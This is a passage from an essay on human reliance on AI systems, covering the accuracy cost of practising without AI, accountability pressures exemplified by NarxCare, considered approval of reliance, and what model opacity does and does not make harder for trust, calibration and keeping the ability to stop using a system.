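Keeping a skill can cost accuracy now. Suppose the user in the 100-case example stays at 70% only by working without AI on one extra day in ten. With outages on another day in ten, her overall accuracy is

0.8 × 81% + 0.2 × 70% = 78.8%.

She loses 1.1 points by practising and still beats the user who always defers, at 77.5%. But if outages happen on only one day in a hundred, both of them get about 79.8%, and practising gains her almost nothing unless errors on that day are unusually serious. A kidney specialist who practised on real patients in this way would also misdiagnose some of them for the sake of future ones. Simulators avoid this problem, and so would answering before looking at the AI's advice, as Schemmer's participants had to, though this takes longer and people in a hurry will skip it.

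Holding people accountable can also damage calibration. NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted, can count painkillers the patient bought for a pet. A doctor who knows this has a good reason to overrule the system, but Buijsman and colleagues report that doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk losing their licences and even being prosecuted. If people face blame for overruling a system and none for following it, they will follow it when they shouldn't. An employer could reduce this pressure by reviewing cases where people wrongly followed the system as well as cases where they wrongly overruled it.

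A person may also approve of reliance that is unhealthy by other criteria. Someone might know that she is forgetting how to find her way around, and not care. Her approval should probably be decisive if only she will be affected when she gets lost, but it should count for much less if she drives an ambulance and patients depend on her.

### What opacity makes harder

Opacity makes it harder to have good grounds for trust, because users have to rely on a record of results that may not cover their case or the current version. It affects calibration more, because a chatbot that gives a fluent wrong answer about ibuprofen may give no warning, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had one and overlooked it. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most wrong answers even to puzzles they could have checked. Lange's last condition is also difficult to meet, since users who cannot see what a system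 took into account have to guess whether it missed something.

People can give considered approval only if they know what a system is doing to them, and Jakesch's participants mostly did not. As with companion apps, it would help if companies were open about their aims, even if the model remained opaque. Companies can also be held responsible for harm that nobody can trace to a cause inside a model, as long as the law does not require the victim to find that cause.

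Opacity has much less effect on whether people can keep their skills and stop using a system. A hospital can train its staff to work without a system, and keep a tested procedure for switching it off, even if it doesn't know how the system reaches its answers. These precautions cost money every year and may seem wasteful while the system works, but a hospital can take them now, without waiting for interpretability research to succeed.
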